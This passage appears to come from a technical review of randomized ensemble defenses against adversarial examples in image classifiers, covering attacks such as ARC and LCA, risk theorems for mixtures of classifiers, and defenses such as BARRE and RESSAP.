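LCA had less computation available than the other attacks. Against a five-member mixture, its 50 iterations required at most 750 gradients per image, while ARC could use up to 4,000 and averaged-loss PGD up to 2,500 from each starting point. PGD also had five restarts, while LCA and ARC had none.

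LCA was the strongest attack on every ensemble with adversarially robust members. With a budget of 0.03, it lowered their accuracy by 3.8 to 6.5 points more than ARC did, including on the ensembles of three and eight members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues emphasize this comparison, but averaged-loss PGD was stronger than ARC on all of these ensembles except BARRE. LCA's advantage over the stronger of the two on each ensemble averages about 3 points and is as small as 0.6 points for MRBoost with ResNet-18 members.

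ARC's poor performance is surprising because Dbouk and Shanbhag had found it slightly stronger than averaged-loss PGD on ensembles of adversarially trained networks. However, they used an $\ell_2$ budget, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gave PGD many more chances to succeed. Evaluators can't assume that the attack that exposed BAT's weakness will also be stronger against an ensemble of robust members.

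LCA isn't always the strongest attack either. With a budget of 0.03, averaged-loss PGD was the strongest on all three sizes of ADP ensemble and on the GAL ensemble of eight. On the GAL ensemble, it left 3.9 percent accuracy, compared with 11.7 percent for ARC and 15.9 percent for LCA. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that the GAL members' gradients differ near the original image, although perturbations that fool many members at once exist further away. An attack that keeps targeting all eight members can reach those perturbations, while one that builds up a group step by step may get stuck.

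### Hardness does not protect the ensemble

Reporting only LCA's result for the GAL ensemble of eight would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 12 points. Combining all three attacks would give a tighter upper bound, but the true value could still be lower.

The DVERGE ensemble of three networks shows how far such a bound can fall. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's test, ARC left it with 14.88 percent accuracy. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used a slightly smaller budget and averaged over three training runs. In their test, ARC with up to 200 iterations left 5.8 percent, and LCA left 1.9 percent. With equal weights, 1.9 percent accuracy means that all three networks were wrong at once on at least 94.3 percent of images.

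The NP-hardness theorems imply only that no efficient method for finding the worst perturbation is likely to work for every possible set of members. A particular image may still be easy to attack, and the theorems have little bearing on an ensemble with only a few members. An attacker also doesn't need the worst perturbation, since any perturbation that fools enough of the members will do. And an attacker can use all of the available computation on one image, while an evaluator has to divide it among thousands of test images.

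Single networks have the same theoretical protection, because proving that no perturbation fools a network is also NP-hard. Yet PGD easily fools normally trained networks.

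## When can choosing among classifiers at random lower the risk at all?

Even against an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation, a randomized ensemble can have a lower adversarial risk than its best member, but only if the members' weaknesses differ in a particular way. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) derive the exact condition for two members. Their result applies to any two classifiers, including deep networks, and to any data.

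### Five kinds of image

With two members, every image falls into one of five groups, depending on what the attacker can do within the budget. The table gives the highest expected loss the attacker can cause in each group when the sampling weights are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$.

| What the attacker can do | Share of images | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but never both at once | $p_1$ | $\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$ |
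| Fool both members with one perturbation | $p_2$ | 1 |
| Fool only member 1 | $p_3$ | $\alpha_1$ |
| Fool only member 2 | $p_4$ | $\alpha_2$ |
| Fool neither member | $p_5$ | 0 |

(If a member already misclassifies the unaltered image, the attacker fools it by doing nothing.)

The ensemble's adversarial risk is the average over the groups:

$$R=p_1\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)+p_2+p_3\alpha_1+p_4\alpha_2.$$

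Member 1 alone has risk $R_1=p_1+p_2+p_3$, and member 2 alone has risk $R_2=p_1+p_2+p_4$.

As $\alpha_1$ goes from 0 to 1, the graph of $R$ consists of two straight lines that meet at $\alpha_1=1/2$, where the maximum switches from one weight to the other. The lowest point of such a graph is at one of the ends or at the bend. The defender therefore has only three options to compare: member 1 alone, member 2 alone, and the equal mixture, whose risk is

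$$R=\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2-p_1).$$

If member 1 is better, this risk is lower than $R_1$ exactly when $p_1>R_2-R_1$. In general, randomizing gives a lower risk than either member if and only if $p_1>|R_1-R_2|$, and equal weights are then the only optimal weights.

Suppose two members have risks of 0.50 and 0.54, and on 10 percent of images the attacker can fool either member but never both at once. The equal mixture has a risk of $(0.50+0.54-0.10)/2=0.47$. Compared with using member 1 alone, the mixture halves the loss on that 10 percent, which lowers the risk by 0.05. It also sends half the queries to member 2, whose risk is 0.04 higher, which adds 0.02. If the share were 3 percent, the mixture's risk would be 0.505, and the defender should use member 1 alone.

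If the better member, member 1, had a weight of 0.9 and the other had 0.1, the attacker would target member 1 on the images where either can fail. The risk would then be 0.494, only slightly below member 1's own 0.50.

Evaluators can also use this result to check an attack. Under the best possible attack, weights such as 0.8 and 0.2 can't be the only best choice. If a search over weights settles on such values, as the searches for BAT did, that suggests the attack missed damaging perturbations.

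### A 50 percent limit for BAT

The attacker can fool both members separately on the images counted in $p_1$, so $p_1$ cannot exceed either member's risk. The equal mixture's risk is therefore at least half the larger of the two risks. Whatever the weights,

$$R\ \ge\ \min\Big\{\tfrac12\max(R_1,R_2),\ \min(R_1,R_2)\Big\}.$$

Dbouk and Shanbhag apply this to BAT, whose second member has a risk of 1. The right-hand side is then the smaller of 1/2 and the first member's risk, $R_1$. If $R_1$ is at least 1/2, no choice of weights gives more than 50 percent robust accuracy. If $R_1$ is below 1/2, the defender should use the first member alone.

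The first member of the original CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 46 percent accuracy under PGD, so its risk was at least 0.54. Pinot and colleagues did not report the second member's risk, but Dbouk and Shanbhag found a risk of 1 when they rebuilt the ensemble. If the original's was also 1, the ensemble's accuracy under attack could be at most 50 percent, yet Pinot and colleagues reported 55. Reaching 50 percent would require equal weights and no image on which one perturbation fools both members. With the weights that Pinot and colleagues used, the same reasoning gave the earlier limit of 47.6 percent.

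### More than two members

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the best weights for a three-member ensemble are always among ten candidates. Three candidates put all the weight on one member, three split it equally between two members, and one splits it equally among all three. The remaining three give one member a weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

Such unequal weights can be best. Suppose that on half the images the attacker can fool either member 1 alone or members 2 and 3 together. On the other half, the attacker can fool member 2 or member 3, but not both, and never member 1. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give a risk of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=0.375$. Equal weights give 0.5, as does always using member 1.

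For $M$ members, sorted so that $R_1\le R_2\le\dots\le R_M$, the paper proves that

$$\min_{k}\frac{R_k}{k}\ \le\ R\ \le\ R_M.$$

The lower bound describes an ideal ensemble of $k$ equally weighted members in which the attacker can never fool two at once. The attacker can fool some member on at least a fraction $R_k$ of images, and fooling one member causes a loss of $1/k$.

The upper bound means that a randomized ensemble is never worse than its worst member, but an averaged ensemble can be. Suppose two members are each wrong on a different half of the images, with very high confidence when wrong and low confidence when right. The averaged ensemble outputs the confident member's prediction and is wrong on every image, while the randomized ensemble is wrong half the time.

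If only the first member is robust and the attacker can fool each of the others on every image, the lower bound becomes the smaller of $R_1$ and $1/M$. Such an ensemble can have a lower risk than its first member only if $M>1/R_1$. The original CIFAR-10 BAT ensemble just meets this condition, because it has two members and $1/0.54$ is 1.85, although Dbouk and Shanbhag write that BAT violates it. Their own $\ell_2$ version does violate it, because its first member had a risk of about 0.38 and the ensemble would have needed at least three members.

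### Why real ensembles stay far from the ideal

The eight independently trained networks in the earlier $\ell_2$ test each had a risk of about 0.38. The lower bound would allow an ensemble of them to have a risk as low as $0.38/8$, or about 95 percent robust accuracy. The measured gain over one network was less than three points, which would put the ensemble's robust accuracy at about 65 percent.

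Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the difficulty to perturbations that transfer between networks. Transfer moves images from the first group in the table to the second, where randomizing doesn't help. When two members have equal risks, mixing them lowers the risk by $p_1/2$, so a gain of five points requires that, for 10 percent of images, each member can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both.

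The tests of DVERGE showed that low transfer rates do not mean that $p_1$ is large. If an evaluator's attack misses a shared perturbation, the evaluator mistakenly counts that image in the first group and overestimates the benefit of randomizing.

Making the members more different can also make each one weaker. If the first member has a risk of 0.4 and the second a risk above 0.8, the mixture cannot beat the first member, however different their weaknesses are.

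### When a mixture beats the family it came from

In a 2023 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extend the two-member result to mixtures of any number of classifiers, even infinitely many. They start from a base family, such as all linear classifiers, and ask when a mixture of its members has a lower risk than every classifier in the family.

For each input, they compare two amounts of sampling weight. The first is the total weight of the members that the attacker could fool if allowed a separate perturbation for each. The second is the largest weight the attacker can fool with a single perturbation. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a coin game with the same structure as the two-by-two game described earlier. Their Theorem 3.2 states that

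$$\text{risk of the mixture}=\text{weighted average of the members' risks}-\text{average gap}.$$

A mixture therefore has lower risk than every classifier in the family exactly when its average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the lowest risk in the family. With two equally weighted members, the gap is 1/2 on images where the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation, and 0 elsewhere. If the family contains only those two members, the condition is again $p_1>|R_1-R_2|$.

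One of their examples uses four points in the plane. One point holds half the data and has one label, while the other three hold a sixth each and have the other label. The lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier on these data is 1/3, which two different classifiers reach. These two are in the matching-penny arrangement on a sixth of the data, so mixing them equally lowers the risk to $1/3-\tfrac12\times\tfrac16=1/4$.

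The gap can be much larger. Suppose the data consist of a single input, and the family contains the linear classifiers whose boundaries lie exactly $\epsilon$ away from it, one for each direction. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input straight to that classifier's boundary, so each has a risk of 1. But each perturbation fools only one classifier. A mixture of $M$ of them has a risk of $1/M$, which matches the lower bound above, and a mixture spread over all directions has a risk of 0.

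At the other extreme, the classifiers' boundaries enclose the same region at different distances, like contour lines on a map. Whenever the attacker can fool each of two such classifiers, a single perturbation fools both. The gap is therefore always zero, and no mixture does better than the best single classifier.

### Turning a mixture into a deterministic classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that when there are only two labels, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher. The deterministic classifier may lie outside the base family, but they show how to build it from the randomized one.

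With two labels, positive and negative, the mixture outputs "positive" for input $x$ with probability $h(x)$. Each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier $h_t$ that outputs "positive" when $h(x)>t$ and "negative" otherwise.

Now take a negative example. The attacker moves it to the point within the budget where $h$ is highest. If the value there is 0.7, the mixture is wrong with probability 0.7. The same move is the best attack on every $h_t$, and it fools those whose threshold is below 0.7. If the defender picked $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, the attack would succeed 70 percent of the time, just as it does against the mixture. For a positive example, the attacker looks for the lowest value of $h$ instead, and the same argument applies. For a randomized ensemble, therefore,

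$$R(h)=\int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt.$$

The mixture's risk is the average risk of its threshold classifiers, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

In the earlier example on a line, $f_1$ predicts "positive" to the left of $-1/2$ and $f_2$ to the right of $1/2$, and their equal mixture has a risk of 3/4. With a threshold below 1/2, $h_t$ predicts "positive" when either member does, and the attacker can make it err on every example, so its risk is 1. With a threshold of 1/2 or more, $h_t$ predicts "positive" only when both members do, which never happens, so it labels everything negative and has a risk of 1/2. These two risks average to 3/4, the risk of the mixture. The constant classifier that had a lower risk than the mixture is thus one of the mixture's threshold classifiers.

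### What the deterministic classifier costs

For an ensemble, a threshold classifier is a weighted vote. The system has to run the members on every query and add up the weights of those that classify the input as positive, so it loses the main practical advantage of a randomized ensemble, which runs only one member per query. The theorem therefore does not provide an alternative to randomizing for a device that cannot run more than one.

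The defender also has to find a good threshold. The weights of $M$ members have up to $2^M$ different sums, and each can give a different classifier. Equal weights reduce the number to $M$, so ten members give ten candidates instead of up to 1,024. The proof guarantees that one candidate is good enough, but to identify it the defender has to estimate the candidates' adversarial risk, which involves all the difficulties of attacking an ensemble.

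The vote counts the members' labels, while the averaged ensembles used in practice add up their scores. The theorem therefore does not show that averaging scores is at least as robust as drawing a member at random.

Finally, the vote may not belong to the base family. For example, a rule that predicts positive when either of two linear classifiers does can have a boundary with a corner, which no linear classifier has. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that if the union and the intersection of any two positive regions are also positive regions of classifiers in the family, the best randomized ensemble is no better than the best single classifier. The family of all classifiers has this property, but linear classifiers do not. Neural networks of a fixed size generally lack it too, since combining two of them usually takes a larger network.

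The construction also works for defenses that add random noise to the input before classifying it. Their threshold classifiers are versions of randomized smoothing in which the winning label may need more or less than half the votes. With two labels, one of these smoothed classifiers is at least as robust as the original defense, which classifies a single noisy copy. It takes more computation because it runs many noisy copies for every query.

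### Three or more labels

The threshold argument fails with three labels because several labels, or none, may reach the same threshold. With two labels, $h_t$ always assigns exactly one, since an input that doesn't reach the threshold for "positive" gets "negative".

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study when randomizing helps in this case, even if the defender can use any classifier. They assume a finite number of data points. Two points are in conflict if they have different labels and lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other, because the attacker can then move both to the same place.

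Let $q_i$ be the probability of a correct answer that a classifier guarantees at point $i$, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker can bring a group of differently labeled points to one place, the classifier gives only one set of label probabilities there, so the group's $q_i$ add up to at most 1. If point $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the data, the best robust accuracy is

$$\max_q\ \sum_i w_i q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

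A randomized classifier can use any $q_i$ from 0 to 1, so the problem is a linear program. A deterministic classifier is always right or always wrong at a given place, so each $q_i$ must be 0 or 1, which turns the problem into set packing, an NP-hard problem. Dai and colleagues introduced this approach in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) to compute the lowest error any classifier could have under attack.

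The smallest example in the 2025 paper that works for every norm it covers has five equally likely points in a ring, each with its own label. The attacker can move two points to the same input only if they are neighbors. A deterministic classifier gives that input a single label, so it can't protect both neighbors. It can protect at most two of the five points, and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can choose between the two neighbors' labels with equal probability at every such input. Each point is then classified correctly with probability at least 1/2 under any attack, and the risk is 1/2.

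No classifier does better than 1/2. The probabilities in each of the five neighboring pairs add up to at most 1. Adding up the pairs counts every point twice, so the five probabilities add up to at most 2.5.

The ring wouldn't work with only two labels, because neighbors would have to alternate between positive and negative, and five points can't do that all the way around.

An even smaller example uses three equally common points at the corners of a triangle, again with different labels. The attacker can bring any two of them to the same place, but not all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, so its risk is 2/3, while a randomized one can guarantee each point a 1/2 probability of being classified correctly, which gives a risk of 1/2. With $K$ points arranged in the same way in $K$ dimensions, the deterministic risk rises to $1-1/K$, or 0.9 for ten labels, while the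 randomized risk stays at 1/2.

### The structural conditions

These examples illustrate the two ways in which randomizing can help. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues prove that a set of labeled points can support a strict benefit if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some group of points is in conflict pair by pair, but the attacker can't bring the whole group to one place, as in the triangle.
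- The graph of conflicts contains an odd hole or an odd anti-hole. An odd hole is a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points, each in conflict only with its two neighbors. An odd anti-hole is the same pattern with conflicts and non-conflicts exchanged.

Whether randomizing helps also depends on how common each point is. If two non-neighboring points in the ring of five each hold 40 percent of the data, a deterministic classifier can protect both and has a risk of 0.2, and randomizing cannot lower that. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a benefit on a particular data set. A computer can check them efficiently, but deciding whether the benefit reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely.

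Only the second condition matters for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which most of the CIFAR-10 tests used. The region the attacker can reach from a point is then a box with sides parallel to the axes, and if every pair of such boxes overlaps, they all share a point. This rules out the triangle example but not the ring of five.

The paper also proves that under any of the usual norms, including $\ell_\infty$, the difference between the best deterministic and the best randomized risk can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. The data that achieve this are highly artificial. The construction starts from a small graph, and each round replaces the current graph with six linked copies of it. If the starting graph is the ring of five, the paper's formula guarantees a difference of 0.49 after 16 rounds, when there are about 14 trillion points.

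The paper has no experiments, and its constructed examples show only what is possible, so they are not evidence that such differences occur on photographs. For a CIFAR-10 conflict at a budget of 8/255, two images of different classes would have to differ by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale in each of their 3,072 values. Randomizing could improve on the best deterministic classifier only if many such pairs formed odd rings longer than a triangle, because triangles give no benefit under $\ell_\infty$. If no two images of different classes are that close, some deterministic classifier makes no errors even under attack, and any benefit from randomizing would come from the limits of the networks that people can train.

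### Voting over random draws fixed in advance

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, describe another way to make a randomized classifier deterministic. The system draws $T$ random seeds before it answers any queries. For each input, it runs the classifier with each of these same seeds and returns the majority label. The same input therefore always gets the same label, which Ahmadi and colleagues consider desirable for important decisions.

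The attacker can know the seeds, so the vote has to withstand every allowed perturbation with the same fixed seeds. If there are $N$ possible perturbations of an image, Theorem 3.1 uses

$$T=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

seeds, where $\eta$ is a margin and $\delta$ a small probability of failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the seeds, the vote's adversarial risk is at most $\delta$ plus the share of images on which the attacker can raise the randomized classifier's error to $1/2-\eta$ or more.

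Voting makes moderately likely outcomes nearly certain. The correct label still wins the vote if the attacker can raise the chance of error on an image to at most 30 percent, but the vote will probably be wrong if the attacker can raise it to 60 percent. The vote may therefore be more or less robust than the original classifier, depending on how the errors are spread across images. In the worst case allowed by the theorem with $\eta=0.1$, a randomized classifier with a risk of 0.2 yields a vote with a risk of about 0.5. For a risk of 0.47, as in the two-member example, the general bound exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee.

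This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the ring of five. In that example, the attacker can raise the randomized classifier's error to exactly 1/2 at every point, so the guarantee covers none of the points. No deterministic classifier, including a vote, can match the randomized one on those data.

The number of seeds in the theorem is also impractical for images. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula then gives about 87 million seeds.

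In a defense that Dong and Xu published in 2023, three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer are random and untrained, and the network draws new random filters for each query. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained only 11 networks on CIFAR-10, each with its own fixed random filters, and combined their predictions by vote. They compared this with a vote over 30 fresh draws in the original defense. The table gives accuracy in percent with a budget of 8/255.

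| | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| AutoAttack | 67.0 | 65.9 |

Fixing the randomness did not reduce measured accuracy. But the experiment differs from the theorem, because each of the 11 networks was trained for its own filters, while the theorem is about seeds drawn for a classifier that has already been trained. The attacks may also have been weak. AutoAttack is normally stronger than 20 steps of PGD, yet both systems were about 4 points more accurate against it. PGD therefore gives the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy here, and the two systems differ by only half a point under PGD.

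### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Pinot and colleagues claim that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two labels, a deterministic classifier can do at least as well as any randomized one. Both papers allow the defender a very large set of classifiers. If both claims held as stated, every classifier could be improved on, so there would be no best one.

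The theorems assume different attackers. In the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, the attacker incurs a penalty for altering an input, and the guarantee disappears when the penalty is zero. The threshold argument requires the penalty to be zero. Suppose the penalty for altering an example is 0.3, and the change would raise a mixture's error on it from 0 to 0.2. The attacker leaves the example alone because the penalty exceeds the gain. But the same change would fool a fifth of the threshold classifiers with certainty, and against each of those the attacker gains 1 for a penalty of 0.3. The mixture's penalized risk can therefore be lower than the average penalized risk of its threshold classifiers, so the step that guarantees a good deterministic classifier no longer works.

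The penalty is easy to overlook. In their review of related work, Dbouk and Shanbhag write that Pinot and colleagues proved that for every deterministic classifier there is a more robust randomized ensemble, but they don't mention that the proof requires a penalized attacker.

The remaining differences come from which classifiers are available. Pydi and Jog's pure equilibrium requires two labels and a classifier that can use any decision region, while Meunier and colleagues' result covers any set of classifiers, whether or not mixing them helps.

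| Labels | Classifiers the defender can use | Penalty for altering an input | Can randomizing beat every deterministic choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | A limited family | No | Yes, if the average matching penny gap is large enough |
| Two | Any | No | No |
| Two | Sign of any continuous function | Yes | Yes, if the classes overlap everywhere and the attacker can fool the starting classifier |
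| Three or more | Any | No | Yes, on some data |

The two-label theorems don't apply to the standard CIFAR-10 tests, because those tests have ten labels, networks of limited size and no penalty. The two-member condition applies to any pair of these networks, but an evaluator can only estimate $p_1$ and the two risks.

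## Can a randomized ensemble be trained to withstand these attacks?

In 2023, after ARC exposed the weakness of BAT, Dbouk and Shanbhag set out to train more robust randomized ensembles. Their theorems imply that mixing two networks helps only if both are about equally robust and they often fail on different perturbations. BAT produced two networks with different weaknesses, but the second was not robust. The new method, BARRE, also trains its networks one after another, but it attacks each new network during its training.

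### How BARRE builds an ensemble

1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Add a new network and leave the earlier ones unchanged. For each batch of training images, run PGD on the weighted average loss of all the networks, including the new one.
3. Update the new network on the perturbed images and their correct labels.
4. Recompute the sampling weights for the whole ensemble.
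5. When the new network is finished, add the next one in the same way.

The ensemble has to beat the first network used alone. With the best possible weights, the ensemble is never worse than this network.

### Why the new network takes part in the attack

Pinot and colleagues never attack a new BAT member while it trains, so training doesn't correct its weaknesses. Adding a third or fourth member the same way would repeat the problem.

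In BARRE, the perturbations change whenever the new network changes. If the network becomes easy to fool in some direction, PGD can find that direction, and the next update trains the network on the resulting images.

Averaged-loss PGD concentrates on the ensemble members that are most wrong. This is a flaw when evaluating a defense, but it helps in training because it directs the attack at the network that most needs correcting.

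The attack used in training must also target the older networks. If it targeted only the new one, BARRE would produce a set of independently trained robust networks, which tend to share their weaknesses. When the attack targets them all, some perturbations mainly exploit the older networks, and the new network learns to classify those perturbed images correctly. There can then be images on which the attacker can fool an old network or the new one but not both at once, and randomizing is worthwhile only if such images exist.

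### Choosing the sampling weights

For a fixed set of members, the adversarial risk is a convex function of the sampling weights, with corners where the attacker's best choice changes. The best weights often lie at a corner, where the function has no gradient. BARRE therefore uses a subgradient method, which also works at corners.

At the current weights $\alpha$, the method attacks every image in a data set and records $e_i$, the share of images on which member $i$ fails. It then updates the weights by

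$$\alpha\leftarrow\Pi(\alpha-a\,e),$$

where $a$ is a step size and $\Pi$ returns the nearest non-negative weights that sum to 1. Weight moves toward the members that fail least often.

In the earlier pair of members, with risks of 0.50 and 0.54, the attacker can fool either member but never both on 10 percent of images. If the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, the attacker targets member 1 on those images, so member 1 fails on 50 percent of all images and member 2 on 44 percent. Each update with a step size of 1 then moves 0.03 of the weight from member 1 to member 2, until member 2 has more than half. The attacker then targets member 2, so member 1 fails on 40 percent of images and member 2 on 54 percent, and the next update moves 0.07 of the weight back. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the weights settle at the optimum of one half each.

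This procedure, like the one Meunier and colleagues proposed for a fixed list of classifiers, is only as good as the attack it uses. Suppose two members have risks of 0.50 and 0.60, and the attacker can fool either but not both at once on 5 percent of images. The defender should then use the first member alone. But suppose that on another 10 percent of images, a single perturbation would fool both members and the attack fails to find it. The method then treats 15 percent of images as ones where only one member can be fooled at a time, and it chooses equal weights. The defender measures a risk of 0.475, but the true risk is 0.525, which is worse than the first member's.

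### Training on one attack and testing with another

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BARRE with averaged-loss PGD, although they had shown that this attack is unreliable for testing robustness. They had also tried training with ARC, but the resulting ensembles were less robust. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later found that training with either ARC or LCA also gave less robust ensembles, and concluded that using a stronger attack in training does not produce a more robust ensemble.

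One likely reason is that adversarial training is meant to lower the highest cross-entropy an attacker can cause, so it needs perturbations that make the cross-entropy high. ARC and LCA search for perturbations that fool more members, but these may only barely fool each one, which leaves the cross-entropy low. A member-by-member attack may also end with a perturbation that fools only an older network, and such a perturbation does little to train the new one.

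Dbouk and Shanbhag evaluated BARRE with a version of ARC that goes through the members in random order. Testing with a different attack from the one used in training is useful because a network can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust in general. BARRE passes this check in the later tests with a budget of 0.03, where the released ensemble of five ResNet-20s had almost the same accuracy under averaged-loss PGD and ARC. ARC had lowered a BAT ensemble's accuracy by 20 points.

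LCA, published two years after BARRE, lowered the accuracy of the same ensemble to 46.1 percent, compared with 49.9 percent under ARC. The agreement between the other two attacks therefore did not mean that either was close to the worst case.

### Is the ensemble more robust than one network?

The first claim for BARRE is that it is more robust than a single network of the same size, with the same computation per query. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested BARRE against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with several network designs and data sets. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues doubt that the gain matters in practice, because the five-network mixture in the BARRE paper is about as robust as a single ResNet-20 in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper.

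A rough calculation supports them. The single network from 2022 kept 45.7 percent accuracy under PGD and 42.4 percent under ARC with a budget of 8/255 (0.0314). LCA's budget was slightly smaller, at 0.03. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, the BARRE ensemble lost about one point of accuracy under LCA for every additional 0.001. At that rate, it would keep about 44.7 percent at 8/255, which is 2.3 points more than the single network kept under ARC.

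Even that gain is doubtful. The two results come from separate training runs, so some of the difference may be due to training settings. Each figure is also only an upper bound, and the ensemble's is probably looser, because an attack on five networks can miss a good combination of members, a problem that doesn't arise with one network. LCA improved on ARC by 3.8 points on this ensemble, which is more than the gain itself.

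A fairer test would run several attacks on BARRE's first member and on the whole ensemble, and keep the most damaging perturbation of every image for each. The difference between the two scores would estimate how much the later members add, although it could still overstate their contribution.

BARRE compares better with other randomized ensembles. Under LCA at a budget of 0.03, it was 3.4 points more accurate than five ResNet-20s from ordinary adversarial training, though 1.6 points less accurate on clean images. Its lead was also 3.4 points under averaged-loss PGD, but only 0.7 points under ARC. So the stronger attack lowered BARRE's score without removing its advantage. However, the ordinary ensembles came from the group that developed DVERGE, so differences in how the two groups trained their networks, rather than BARRE's method, could explain some or all of the lead.

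BARRE's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. At 0.01, its lead over the ordinary ensemble shrinks to 1 point, and an ensemble of five networks trained with both DVERGE and adversarial training is 4 points more accurate than BARRE. The DVERGE ensemble also classifies 84.0 percent of clean images correctly, compared with BARRE's 76.3 percent, so a defender who expects small perturbations would prefer it. At 0.03, however, it is 6 points less accurate than BARRE.

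Adding members alone does little to help an ensemble withstand these attacks. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarially trained ensembles of three sizes at a budget of 0.03.

| Members | Averaged-loss PGD | ARC | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| 5 | 47.2 | 49.2 | 42.7 |
| 8 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 44.3 |

Under ARC alone, going from three members to eight appears to add 2.6 points. Averaged-loss PGD shows a gain of 0.3 points, and its scores for five and eight members prove that ARC's are too high. LCA shows a gain of 1.9 points, some of which may again come from the attack weakening as the ensemble grows. The ensembles that combine DVERGE with adversarial training show no steady gain, scoring 41.0, 39.9 and 42.5 percent under LCA with three, five and eight members.

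### Does it match an averaged ensemble for less computation?

The second claim is that a randomized ensemble can be as robust as an averaged one while running only one network per query. No one disputes that this reduces computation. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 needs about 41 million multiplications to classify a CIFAR-10 image. BARRE and independently trained networks drawn at random need the same number per query, while an averaged ensemble of five, such as MRBoost builds, needs about 200 million.

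Memory use stays the same, because the device has to store all five networks in both cases. Training BARRE also takes a lot of computation. While the fifth network trains, every attack step requires gradients from all five. If each network trains for the same number of attack steps, BARRE computes $1+2+3+4+5=15$ times as many attack gradients as ordinary adversarial training of one network, while training five networks independently requires 5 times as many.

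The robustness of the two kinds of ensemble is harder to compare because they need different attacks. An averaged ensemble is deterministic, so an evaluator can use AutoAttack and other tools refined on single networks. A randomized ensemble needs an attack that searches over groups of members, and such attacks are still improving. If BARRE, tested with ARC, had the same score as an averaged ensemble, testing BARRE with LCA instead would put it 3.8 points behind.

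The LCA experiments include MRBoost but don't settle this either. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues trained five networks with MRBoost and then drew one at random for each query. Accuracy under LCA was 41.5 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for BARRE. But MRBoost trains its networks to work together, which they can't do when drawn one at a time, so we can infer little from this result about the robustness of their average.

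Zhang and colleagues report that their averaged ensembles outperform larger single models trained end to end. If so, a defender who can run five networks per query should average them instead of running one large network, and has no need to pick one at random. A defender who can run only one network per query must choose between BARRE and a single adversarially trained network, and that choice depends on BARRE's gain of perhaps two points over the single network.

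### Drawing a few small classifiers at a time

Later proposals have seldom been tested against attacks as strong as those used on BARRE. The 2025 version of GaME, for example, was not tested against ARC or LCA. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, a workshop paper by Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (June 2026), uses a much weaker test. It proposes a defense called RESSAP for tasks such as fraud detection, where an attacker wants a malicious input to pass as benign.

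RESSAP uses an existing classifier to score each input feature on importance and robustness. Importance is the share of the total loss in accuracy that comes from shuffling that feature. Robustness is 1 minus the feature's share of the total change in accuracy when small random noise is added. Their sum is the feature's resilience. RESSAP then trains several classifiers on noisy copies of the data, each using only the features that rank highest on one of these scores. For each query, it draws about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their probabilities.

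The resilience score can rank a useless feature level with one of the most useful. A feature with 40 percent of the importance and 40 percent of the sensitivity to noise scores $0.4+(1-0.4)=1$, and a feature that has no effect on the classifier also scores $0+(1-0)=1$.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested RESSAP on 600 synthetic examples with ten features each, using ten classifiers. The table gives their results in percent, including those for versions with one component removed. The last column shows the share of cases in which the attack needed more queries than against the original classifier, a support vector machine.

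| | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success | More queries than original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.2 | 100 | |
| RESSAP | 96.5 | 32.5 | 78.1 |
| Without random drawing | 96.5 | 35.6 | 65.5 |
| Without noise in training | 97.2 | 36.8 | 68.3 |
| Without feature selection | 91.7 | 51.5 | 61.4 |

RESSAP lowers the attacks' success rate by 67.5 points, but the version that always uses the same classifiers lowers it by 64.4. The random draw therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the reduction, though it has more effect on the number of queries.

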